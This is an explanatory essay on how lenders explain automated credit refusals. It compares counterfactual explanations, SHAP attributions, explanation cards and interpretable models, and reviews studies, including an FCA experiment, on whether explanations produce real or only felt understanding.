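To write a letter like the one about the phone bill, a lender has to find out which facts decided the case. A lender with thousands of refusals needs software for this, which usually produces a counterfactual explanation or a feature attribution. Either can describe a refusal accurately and still leave the applicant believing something false.

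### Finding the nearest approval

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations of automated decisions to help people act, so they proposed stating what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

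In their definition, everything except the stated change stays constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. The software therefore looks for the nearest input with another outcome:

```
find the x' that makes distance(x, x') as small as possible,
where score(x') is at or above the pass mark
```

Here x is the applicant's data and x' is the altered version. Under the original formula, the applicant scored -0.2 and would have passed with 4,000 more in income or without the debt collection. The software therefore finds two counterfactuals, "an income of 36,000" and "no debt collection". It can find both by trying different inputs, as an auditor with query access could.

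To find which of the two is nearer, the software has to compare thousands of pounds with numbers of debts. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that most methods measure a change against how much that input varies in the lender's own data. Suppose that incomes at one lender typically vary by 8,000 and collections by 0.5. The extra income is then half the typical variation and the collection is twice it, so the lender tells the applicant about income. Another lender uses the same formula and refuses the same applicant, but its incomes typically vary by only 2,000 and its collections by 1. There, the extra income is twice the typical variation and the collection is equal to it, so this lender tells the applicant about the collection.

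Neither scale reflects how hard a change would be for the applicant. A raise of 4,000 might take years, while getting a stranger's debt off the file might take one letter. Barocas and colleagues think it would be more sensible to measure the money, effort or time a change requires, but that differs from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by prying into people's lives.

The lender could avoid choosing by listing several counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues recommend in many situations. This is easy with two inputs, but with hundreds the lender would have to leave out most of the possible counterfactuals. Lenders that want to keep their models secret also have a reason to disclose little. If a neighbour with no collections is told that 20,000 would have been enough, the neighbour and the applicant can combine their letters to work out the whole decision rule, assuming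 they guess that it is linear.

Refused applicants may welcome counterfactual explanations more than most people do. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found these explanations unpopular in general, but less so after a bad outcome such as a refused loan.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. It is based on a way to share a team's winnings fairly among its players, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 as part of game theory. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score as the winnings.

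The software starts with the baseline values and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average for each input. That average is the input's Shapley value:

```
value of input i =
  sum, over every group S of the other inputs, of
  [ |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]
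```

There are n inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. (Versions of the method differ in how they fill in the baseline values.)

Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000 and has 0.25 collections. That gives a score of -1 + 2 - 0.2 = 0.8, so our applicant is 1.0 below average. With two inputs there are only two orders:

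| Order | Effect of income | Effect of collections |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.8 to 0.4, or -0.4 | 0.4 to -0.2, or -0.6 |
| Collections first | 0.2 to -0.2, or -0.4 | 0.8 to 0.2, or -0.6 |

Income contributes -0.4 and collections -0.6. The order makes no difference because the formula is linear. For such models, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut in which a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. For income, that is 0.05 × (32 - 40) = -0.4.

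The order matters when inputs interact. If the lender doubled the collections penalty for anyone earning under 35,000, the applicant would score -1.0. Switching either income or collections would then lower the score by 0.6 if it came first and by 1.2 if it came second. Each input would get the average, -0.9, although no single switch would change the score by that amount.

### Changing the baseline

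Now suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who earn 30,000 on average and also have 0.25 collections. Income contributes 0.05 × (32 - 30) = +0.1, and collections still contribute -0.6. The applicant, the formula and the refusal are unchanged, but income now counts in the applicant's favour instead of against them. An applicant who saw the +0.1 might conclude that their income was fine, even though earning another 4,000 would have got them the loan.

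American law requires lenders to give people the principal reasons for refusing credit, but lenders have freedom in how they identify those reasons. Barocas and colleagues report that the official guidance suggests comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose all applicants earn 40,000 on average, those near the pass mark earn 30,000, and the refused applicant earns something in between. Income is then a reason for the refusal under the first comparison but not the second. It is unclear whether lenders use either method.

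*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports a similar effect in data from Lending Club, an American loan company. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict defaults and looked at a high-income borrower it would have rejected. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt relative to income each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk. When they compared the borrower only with applicants the model would accept, those factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly want the person asking for an explanation to choose the comparison, and a rejected applicant who asks why others were accepted presumably wants the second one.

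An attribution can also hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly describe a removal company whose hiring model selects men and uses no other information about applicants. SHAP, as first defined, gave equal credit to being male and being good at lifting, because every good lifter in the data was a man. A common variant breaks this link between the inputs and correctly gives lifting ability no credit. If Jane's bank used a model based only on age, the original method could attribute part of the decision to her pension, which would make her case for age discrimination weaker than it should be.

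Small technical choices can also change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a lender wrongly refuses. Age looks important if the explanation software uses her exact age, and less important if it first sorts ages into ranges, though the lender's model is the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that every attribution method relies on such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the baseline and the other choices behind it. That would help an auditor, but few applicants would know how to use this information.

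### What people read into a counterfactual

A counterfactual avoids the baseline problem, because anyone can check it by running the altered application through the model. But applicants naturally assume it also holds for other altered applications. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a bank balance of $4,000, whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. The paper identifies three assumptions she may be making.

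**More is also enough.** She assumes that a balance of $16,000 would work as well. This kind of assumption is safe with our applicant's formula, because a higher income always raises the score. It might fail with a complex model. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant who was told to wait two years, and waited five to be safe, would be refused again.

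Advice based on a counterfactual may not hold once other things change. By the time our applicant has saved the money, she will be 34, and the model may treat 34-year-olds differently. The quickest way for her to earn 36,000 may be to change jobs. If the model also counts years in the current job, the higher income will raise her score but the move will lower it. She may also be turned down if the lender's staff refuse anyone in the first year of a job. The lender may also retrain the model in the meantime. To address this, Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that a counterfactual should bind the lender like a promise.

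**Similar people may need different changes.** She may assume otherwise and tell a friend in much the same position to save another $10,000. Even with our three-number formula, a friend of the applicant who earns 30,000 and also has one collection would reach 34,000 with the same raise, score -0.1 and still be refused.

The last failure occurs even though the formula is very simple, because the nearest counterfactual sits exactly on the pass mark and leaves no margin for error. An applicant who was told to reach 36,000 and reached 35,900 would be rejected. If the lender said 38,000 instead, applicants could miss the target by 2,000 and still get the loan, but the lender would no longer be asking for the smallest change that leads to approval.

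With complex models, an applicant can't tell how far any of these assumptions hold. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour if it has no margin around either the suggested values or the applicant's own. In their example, which uses a random forest (a common type of model that combines many decision trees), somebody who worked slightly more hours than the counterfactual suggested would be refused again.

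People also draw conclusions about the world outside the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, told participants that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000 for their friend Tom. Some participants also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend that Tom get a plant, an expensive haircut or an advanced degree to earn more.

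In two experiments with 364 people altogether, those who read counterfactuals recommended these steps more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. Yet both groups thought the factors were about equally good at predicting salaries, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed beliefs about causes. The effect was fairly small, and it shrank when Tešić and Hahn added a note that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations do not show what causes higher pay.

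Unlike in the case of Tom's salary, changing the model's input can change the lender's decision about a loan. The applicant would be right to think that removing the collection would get the loan approved, but wrong to infer that the collection made them less able to repay or that clearing it would make them more able.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that lenders add a card to each explanation, listing which conclusions are safe to draw. Their example uses a simple decision tree trained on old German credit data. According to the card, a refused applicant should open a savings account with at least 100 marks in it. Any larger sum will also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing and other loans make no difference. The card includes a warning that a new job or another dependant might change the result, and a note that people under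 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks get the same refusal and advice.

A bare counterfactual can leave out the warning about the checking account. Without that warning, someone who went to a bank to open a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit and be refused again without knowing why.

A card for our applicant could read: "You would qualify with an income of 36,000 or more and one debt collection. Each further collection raises the income you need by 16,000. We do not lend to people in the first year of a job." The sample card by Günther and colleagues omits how long the lender will keep using the model, so ours should also include a date until which the lender will honour the offer.

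Cards require more work from the lender, which has to test the model on many cases around the applicant's. Sometimes this testing will show that the advice works only within a tiny range. Günther and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the applicant at least finds out that the advice is fragile. They also made a SHAP card for doctors, which they admit is more technical.

The paper leaves testing the cards on lay readers to future work. The loan card has four paragraphs of conditions, and people who struggled with model cards might struggle with these cards too. The paper also doesn't test its claim that applicants make the three assumptions, though the claim is plausible.

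### Ranges instead of single values

A lender could build some of this information into the counterfactual by giving a range, such as "an income between 36,000 and 44,000". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared these interval counterfactuals with the usual single-point kind in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They recruited 236 people online to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. One group got no explanations, and the others got feature importance scores from SHAP, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described what would have made the system predict a price 50,000 lower.

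For the first 20 houses, participants saw the system's prediction and the explanation, then estimated the true price. The table shows how much smaller their errors were than those of the group without explanations. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated after a statistical transformation of the errors.

| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.10 | 0.163 |
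| Point counterfactual | 0.12 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | 0.16 | below 0.05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, and the gap between 0.12 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance, so they overstate their results when they write that these "clearly show the superiority" of intervals.

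For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and what the system would predict, before seeing either. No group did significantly better than any other. This task is closer to that of a refused applicant, who needs to predict how the lender's system will treat a new application. In a last round of 30 houses, the interval group let the AI system make the estimate more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all the facts about the house. The study did not vary the system's accuracy, so it can't show whether this extra reliance was justified.

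The participants were also estimating the prices of houses they had no stake in, using ten facts about each house. An applicant who has been refused once and has a single target to reach might find a range more useful than the participants did, or might look only at its lower end.

### Explanations written by language models

A lender could ask a language model to turn the software's results into a letter. Given attributions of -0.4 for income and -0.6 for collections, the model might write: "The main reason was a debt collection. Your income was also rather low, and people on lower incomes often struggle to repay."

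The first sentence matches the numbers. The remark about low income depends on the comparison with people who earn 40,000, which the letter leaves out. The statement about people who struggle to repay has no basis in the numbers, because an attribution shows how far income moved the score, not why the lender's model gives higher scores to people with higher incomes. All three claims are stated with equal confidence, so the applicant can't tell which ones the numbers support.

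The lender can check some of the text. If the letter says that an income of 36,000 would have been enough, software can run the application with that income through the scoring model before the letter goes out. Instead of using a language model, the lender can also fill computed values into fixed templates, as Günther and colleagues suggest. This makes the letters duller but leaves no room for invented reasons. In Jane's case, the bank's chatbot may have no results from the scoring system. If so, its answer about whether her age counted is a guess, even if it is well written.

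*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can reliably explain decisions they make themselves. It covered seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, given only age and education. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could give each model every case and see exactly where its answer changed.

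They then asked each model to alter a case so that its answer would change, and gave the altered case to the same model in a new conversation. The alterations nearly always worked, but they were much larger than necessary. When asked to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Telling our applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of 200,000 and no debts would be similarly true but unhelpful.

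When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most of the suggested changes were too small to alter the answer. In the income task, the share that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases in any task. An applicant who received such an explanation might raise their income to the suggested figure and be refused again.

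The most likely explanation for these failures is that the models were bad at predicting their own answers. Inconsistent answers don't explain them, because when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed alterations failed every time. Errors in calculating distances between cases don't explain them either, since the models could do this reliably.

Some of the models, such as o3, write out their reasoning before they answer, but this did not appear to help. This is a reason to be cautious about stated reasoning in general, though Mayne and colleagues tested predictions about altered cases, not whether the reasoning was faithful. If the stated reason for a refusal is the debt collection, a lender could test it by deleting the collection and running the application again. A second refusal would show that the collection wasn't decisive, while an approval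 would show that it mattered, though the model might still have used other facts that it left out of its reasoning.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before. The much more capable models that have since replaced them may well do better, but the more capable models in the study were not consistently better at this task. A lender should therefore test its current model before sending applicants the model's explanations of its own decisions. The lender also doesn't need to rely on those explanations, because ordinary search software can find counterfactuals for a language model by trying different inputs, just as it does for a formula.

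### Replacing opaque models with readable ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate.

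Lundberg and Lee accepted part of this when they introduced SHAP, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They developed SHAP because complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets. I doubt that this holds for loans. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, trained a simple points-based model and a small neural network on 1,000 German credit records and found that they performed about equally well.

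One reply to Rudin is that a statement about one case, such as "without the collection, we would have approved the loan", can be true even if it leaves out most of the model. Rudin's argument works better against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. But if people apply a statement about one case to others, as Günther and colleagues expect, her objection applies again, most strongly to the most complex models. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP values behave as people would like when a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, so these explanations are most dependable for the models that least need explaining.

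Other replies are practical. John-Mathews accepts that a transparent model is not always possible, for example in image recognition, but that hardly applies to a lender that looks at a few facts on a form. Barocas and colleagues list several reasons businesses like partial explanations, including that they protect trade secrets and do not limit a model's complexity. These advantages go to the lender and give an applicant little reason to prefer partial explanations.

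John-Mathews tested how well people could use each kind of explanation. A panel of 400 French adults, chosen to match the population by age and gender, imagined that a bank had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. The others saw the simple model's points system, Shapley values for the neural network, or counterfactuals for the neural network. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two.

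| Question | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this fact count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How should you change your request? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would other changes do? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values were the best at showing whether a fact had helped or hurt, but almost no use for deciding what to change. Likewise, in the worked example, the applicant cannot work out from -0.4 for income how much more to earn. Counterfactuals helped people change their request, but they covered only the amount and length of the loan, and people who saw them did worse on other facts than people who saw no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything else.

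The points system had the best results overall, which supports Rudin. The comparison is imperfect because the groups saw explanations of two different models, though John-Mathews chose a case where the explanations would have been the same for both. The participants also had only six facts to consider, and a points system with sixty would be much harder to use.

Even so, people who had the whole model in front of them got about a third of the questions wrong, perhaps partly because the rules were surprising. Asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 improved the chance of approval, and owning life insurance instead of a car reduced it. A reader might reasonably take these for misprints. The points show that the model works this way, but someone at the bank would have to explain why, or admit that it makes no sense.

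A readable model gives the refused applicant an easier formula, but the applicant would still have to find the pass mark, put the right figures in and work out what to do about the result. The lender can do this for the applicant. It still has to write a letter explaining the decision, but it can check every sentence by hand.

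## Felt understanding and tested understanding

A refused applicant who has worked through a lender's formula or read its letter may wrongly believe they understand the decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that studies of explanations for non-experts typically measure how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the system, or how well they say they understand it. It cites a survey of such studies, which found that results often differ between measures.

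### What understanding a refusal could mean

An applicant might understand the refusal in any of five senses, which the table lists from weak to strong.

| Kind of understanding | Question for the applicant | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one understands | Does the refusal make sense to you? | Ratings, for example from 1 to 7 |
| Recalling the factors | What did the lender look at, and what counted most? | Factual questions |
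| Predicting other cases | Would the lender approve you at 34,000? | Comparing people's predictions with the model's output |
| Spotting an error | Is anything wrong with this decision? | Planting errors and counting who finds them |
| Acting on it | What will you do now? | Asking people to choose a change or write a complaint |

The first row is felt understanding, and the next three are tested understanding. To act, the applicant needs understanding as well as time, confidence and somebody to complain to. John-Mathews tested a small part of acting by asking people how they would change a refused loan request, and Bogucka and colleagues tested another part with their emails to a supermarket.

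Someone who succeeds at one of these may fail at the next. An applicant may remember that the lender looked at income and debt collections but be unable to say whether an income of 34,000 would be enough. An applicant who has the three-number formula can calculate the score of -0.2, see that it is below the pass mark, and conclude that the refusal was right, even though the debt in the file belongs to someone else.

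The levels in the table don't quite build on one another, either. An applicant who has never seen the formula will notice a stranger's debt in their file as soon as the lender shows it to them. To find this error, they need to know about their own life but hardly anything about the model. To notice that the lender gives far too much weight to an old debt, however, they need to know roughly how the model works and have a view on how a sensible lender would decide.

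### Predicting an admissions algorithm

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured both felt and tested understanding in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They built an algorithm that sorts applicants to an American master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Like the loan formula, it multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds the results, but it uses 15 facts, such as test scores and grades.

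The researchers recruited 199 people online, about 70% of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. One group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considers. The others saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions, on one of four web pages. Two of the pages had a bar chart showing how the weighted facts added up to the decision. Two of the pages were interactive, so people could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision. On the static pages, they could only browse fixed profiles.

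Everyone then answered 12 questions. Five asked what the algorithm would decide or which of three applicants had the best chance. Four asked which change would help an applicant most. The other three asked about facts whose names the researchers had hidden. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, so a correct answer about grades would not show they had learned anything from the page.

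Participants also rated the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| What participants saw | Correct answers (out of 12) | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static page | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static page with workings | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive page | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
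| Interactive page with workings | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

The static page without the workings may not have helped, since its small advantage over the list could be due to chance. The other three pages clearly improved people's scores. Cheng and colleagues estimate that interactive pages added about two correct answers and showing the workings added about one. The averages in the table imply somewhat smaller gains, apparently because Cheng and colleagues grouped the people who had only a list with those who saw the static page without the workings.

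Judging by the sample questions in the paper, someone who guessed every answer would have got between four and five right. The people with only a list did about that well, so they had learned almost nothing about the algorithm. Yet their average rating of 4.7 was above the middle of the scale, meaning they leaned towards agreeing that they understood it.

People can also understand more than they think they do. Seeing how the algorithm worked raised people's test scores but did not significantly raise how well they felt they understood it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was, or that the extra mental effort made them less confident.

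Participants who described themselves as more comfortable with technology also felt that they understood the algorithm better, but they did not score higher. Those with a university degree answered about one more question correctly, though they did not feel that they understood any better. If a lender asked its customers whether its explanations were clear, their answers would therefore partly reflect how comfortable they felt with technology.

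### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

Cheng and colleagues asked people what the algorithm would do, but not whether it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (first released in 2018, final version 2021). They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

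All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction from the model. The researchers varied only whether they described the model as using two facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or all eight, and whether they showed its weights. Any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, including a group that had no model. For each apartment, the participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that their guesses about the model were wrong by these amounts on average:

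| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight facts | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Showing the weights of the two-fact model reduced the error by more than a third. Showing the weights of the eight-fact model did not help, and people who saw them made the worst guesses of the four groups. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the same group also guessed worst when they repeated the experiment. Eight weights are still very few. The admissions algorithm had 15, and even a small neural network may have thousands.

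To see whether people would catch the model's mistakes, the researchers included two apartments with strange layouts. One, which they had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whether or not the layout made sense, so the two surplus bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction.

People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, even though the number responsible for the mistake was on their screens. The researchers had expected them to correct this mistake better. People who saw the weights also made larger errors on the other strange apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The participants who had no model priced that apartment best, although they did worse than everyone else on ordinary apartments.

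A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer did any harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons. The first is that people busy with the weights may overlook a strange layout, and pricing the apartments first may have made them look at the layouts properly. The second is that in the first two experiments, people who understood the model well had correctly guessed its inflated price, and may have stuck too closely to that guess.

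In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers removed the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the mistakes, so sticking to an earlier guess cannot fully explain this. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, the researchers found no significant difference between those who could see the weights and those who could not.

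A lender could use this remedy when an applicant's file contains something unusual for that person, such as a debt from a company that appears nowhere else in their records. In its letter, the lender could ask the applicant to check that item before explaining how the score works. But nobody in these experiments was checking their own file, and people know more about their own debts than about New York apartments. The participants were also using the model to judge something else, which made them more like a lender's employees than applicants.

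The experiments do not justify withholding weights from experts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they designed the strange apartments by looking at the weights, which made it easy to see that the model overvalued bathrooms. Finding this flaw would have been harder if the model had been hidden. An auditor looking for flaws would use the weights in the same way, whereas the participants were estimating a price and had no reason to suspect that the model misjudged bathrooms.

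### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The closest test of a refused applicant's situation comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. For its research note *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 British adults online and showed each of them five decisions on credit card applications. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as correct, and either accepted or challenged each decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer.

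Two of the decisions were correct, an approval and a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a debt collection that, according to the profile, did not exist. In another, it refused someone because of debt collections alone, ignoring their income of £180,000 and their low use of existing credit. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

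Each participant received one of four kinds of letter:

- **A plain list** of all the facts available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It did not say which facts mattered.
- **The factors** the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- **A combined letter** with the factors, their importance and effect, and also their averages and sources.
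- **The combined letter with the decision rule**, meaning the exact condition for approval or refusal.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters. For the correct approval, the rule was that the algorithm accepts anyone whose numbers of recent debt collections and late payments are each "less than 0.5", which means zero because both are whole numbers.

The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly. It leaves out the letter with only the factors, which did slightly better overall than the combined letter but worse than the plain list.

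| Decision | Plain list | Combined letter | Combined letter with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on a debt that did not exist | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based too heavily on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 78% | 75% |

People who knew the exact rule did 7 percentage points worse overall than people with a plain list. They did 18 points worse when the algorithm relied too heavily on one fact, and 20 points worse when it ignored relevant facts. Adding the rule to the combined letter accounted for 12 of the 18 points, but only 5 of the 20. In the second case, people with the combined letter alone already did 15 points worse than people with the plain list.

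Felt understanding, by contrast, was higher with the rule. Of the people given the plain list, 62% thought they had enough information and 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 78% and 76% of those given the rule. If the FCA had asked only for opinions, the letter with the worst test results would have looked better than the plain list.

Results on three factual questions were mixed. With the plain list, 67% of people could name the most important fact, compared with 85% with the rule, which is unsurprising because the plain list did not give this information. Most people correctly answered whether fewer debt collections help an application, 86% with the plain list and about the same share with the rule. But only 46% of people with the plain list, and about 34% with the rule, correctly said that the algorithm was for flagging risky applications for an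 employee to review.

So the rule made people better at saying that debt collections mattered most, but worse at noticing when the lender had given collections too much weight. Recalling the factors and spotting an error are different abilities, because the same letter can improve one and weaken the other.

### Why the rule might have done harm

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that errors are easier to see when there is less to read. The factors and combined letters listed fewer facts than the plain list, which may be why slightly more people noticed the debt that did not exist. Adding the rule gave people more to read and reduced the share who noticed by 2 points.

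The other hypothesis is that seeing a rule changes what people think their job is. Somebody who reads "the lender refuses anyone with a recent debt collection" can confirm that the applicant has one and accept the refusal because the lender followed its rule, without asking whether the rule makes sense. Somebody who has only a list of facts has no rule to check, and so has to ask whether a sensible lender would turn this person down. This would also explain why people with the rule felt more confident, since checking a rule gives a clear answer.

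The applicant could make the same mistake with the lender's formula. After doing the sum correctly, they may feel the matter is settled without having asked whether 0.8 points is a reasonable penalty for one old debt.

The design of the letters may also account for part of the gap between the plain list and the combined letter. In the plain list, an income of £280,000 would have stood next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000. The other letters left out facts that the algorithm had not used, so participants could find the income in the applicant's profile but had no average to compare it with. This difference cannot explain the further drop with the rule, because the letters with and without the rule were otherwise the same.

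Belton and colleagues did not design the experiment to test why the letters had these effects, so all three explanations are conjectures. The wording may also have mattered. "Less than 0.5" is a strange way to say that someone must have no debt collections, and a plainer sentence might have left people with more attention for the rest of the case.

### How far the FCA's results reach

Every participant received some kind of letter, so the experiment cannot show whether the plain list helped anyone, or whether knowing the rule is worse than knowing nothing. Belton and colleagues considered including a group that received no information, but thought that asking people to judge an unexplained decision would not be very informative.

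The applicants were also hypothetical. Real applicants would care more about the outcome and might challenge a refusal whatever was in the letter. In the experiment, a participant who challenged every refusal and accepted the approval would have scored 80%, close to the 82% for the plain list. Most participants with the plain list did not do this, since 94% of them accepted the correct refusal. But the overall scores depend on the researchers' choice to make three of the five decisions wrong. At a lender that makes fewer mistakes, adding the rule would lower the overall score by less, and the harm would fall on the people who were wrongly refused.

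A more serious difficulty is the definition of "correct". Belton and colleagues built a simple model from real credit files to predict who would miss a payment in the next 12 months, and counted a decision as correct if it matched the model's predictions. But lenders have other criteria, and a lender might reasonably refuse anyone with a recent debt collection, even someone earning £180,000 a year. A participant who read that rule and accepted the refusal may have concluded that lenders are entitled to set their own policies, which is a defensible view and not a failure of understanding.

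This problem does not affect the result for the nonexistent debt, because participants could check the letter against the profile. In every group, more than 90% caught the error. This is the most encouraging result for our applicant, whose file may contain a stranger's debt. But to catch such an error, people needed to see the data the lender had used about them, which a release of weights does not contain.

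### The illusion of understanding

Long before anyone tested explanations of AI, psychologists had found that people overrate their understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, people feel they know how a zipper or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses. The same paper describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen an AI system's explanations felt they understood its behaviour but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

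People have this illusion about human decision-makers too, and more strongly. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people to rate how well they understood the way a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist, or an algorithm doing the same job, reaches a decision. Half of the participants gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

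| Decision-maker | Rating straight away | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing the same risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing the same interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading the same scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings for humans more than those for algorithms, and most of the difference between judge and algorithm disappeared. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that another person does much the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are very bad at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is easy. Before explaining, the first group rated the judge 3.76 on average and the second group 4.64. Both groups rated the algorithm about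 4.

An applicant might therefore prefer a loan officer to the scoring system because a person's reasons seem easier to grasp, but that impression may be wrong. The officer may have disliked the applicant's accent, or may not know what decided the case. This doesn't excuse the lender from explaining its system, but an applicant's sense of having understood a human decision is a poor standard for judging an explanation of an automated one. The ratings in the last column also show only how well people felt they understood, because Bonezzi and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict what a judge would do.

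People can have this illusion without reading an explanation. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people feel they understand an algorithm better when they merely believe they can get an explanation of it. In their account, knowing that the explanation is available makes people feel empowered, and people mistake this feeling for understanding. They may then rely on the algorithm's output without good reason.

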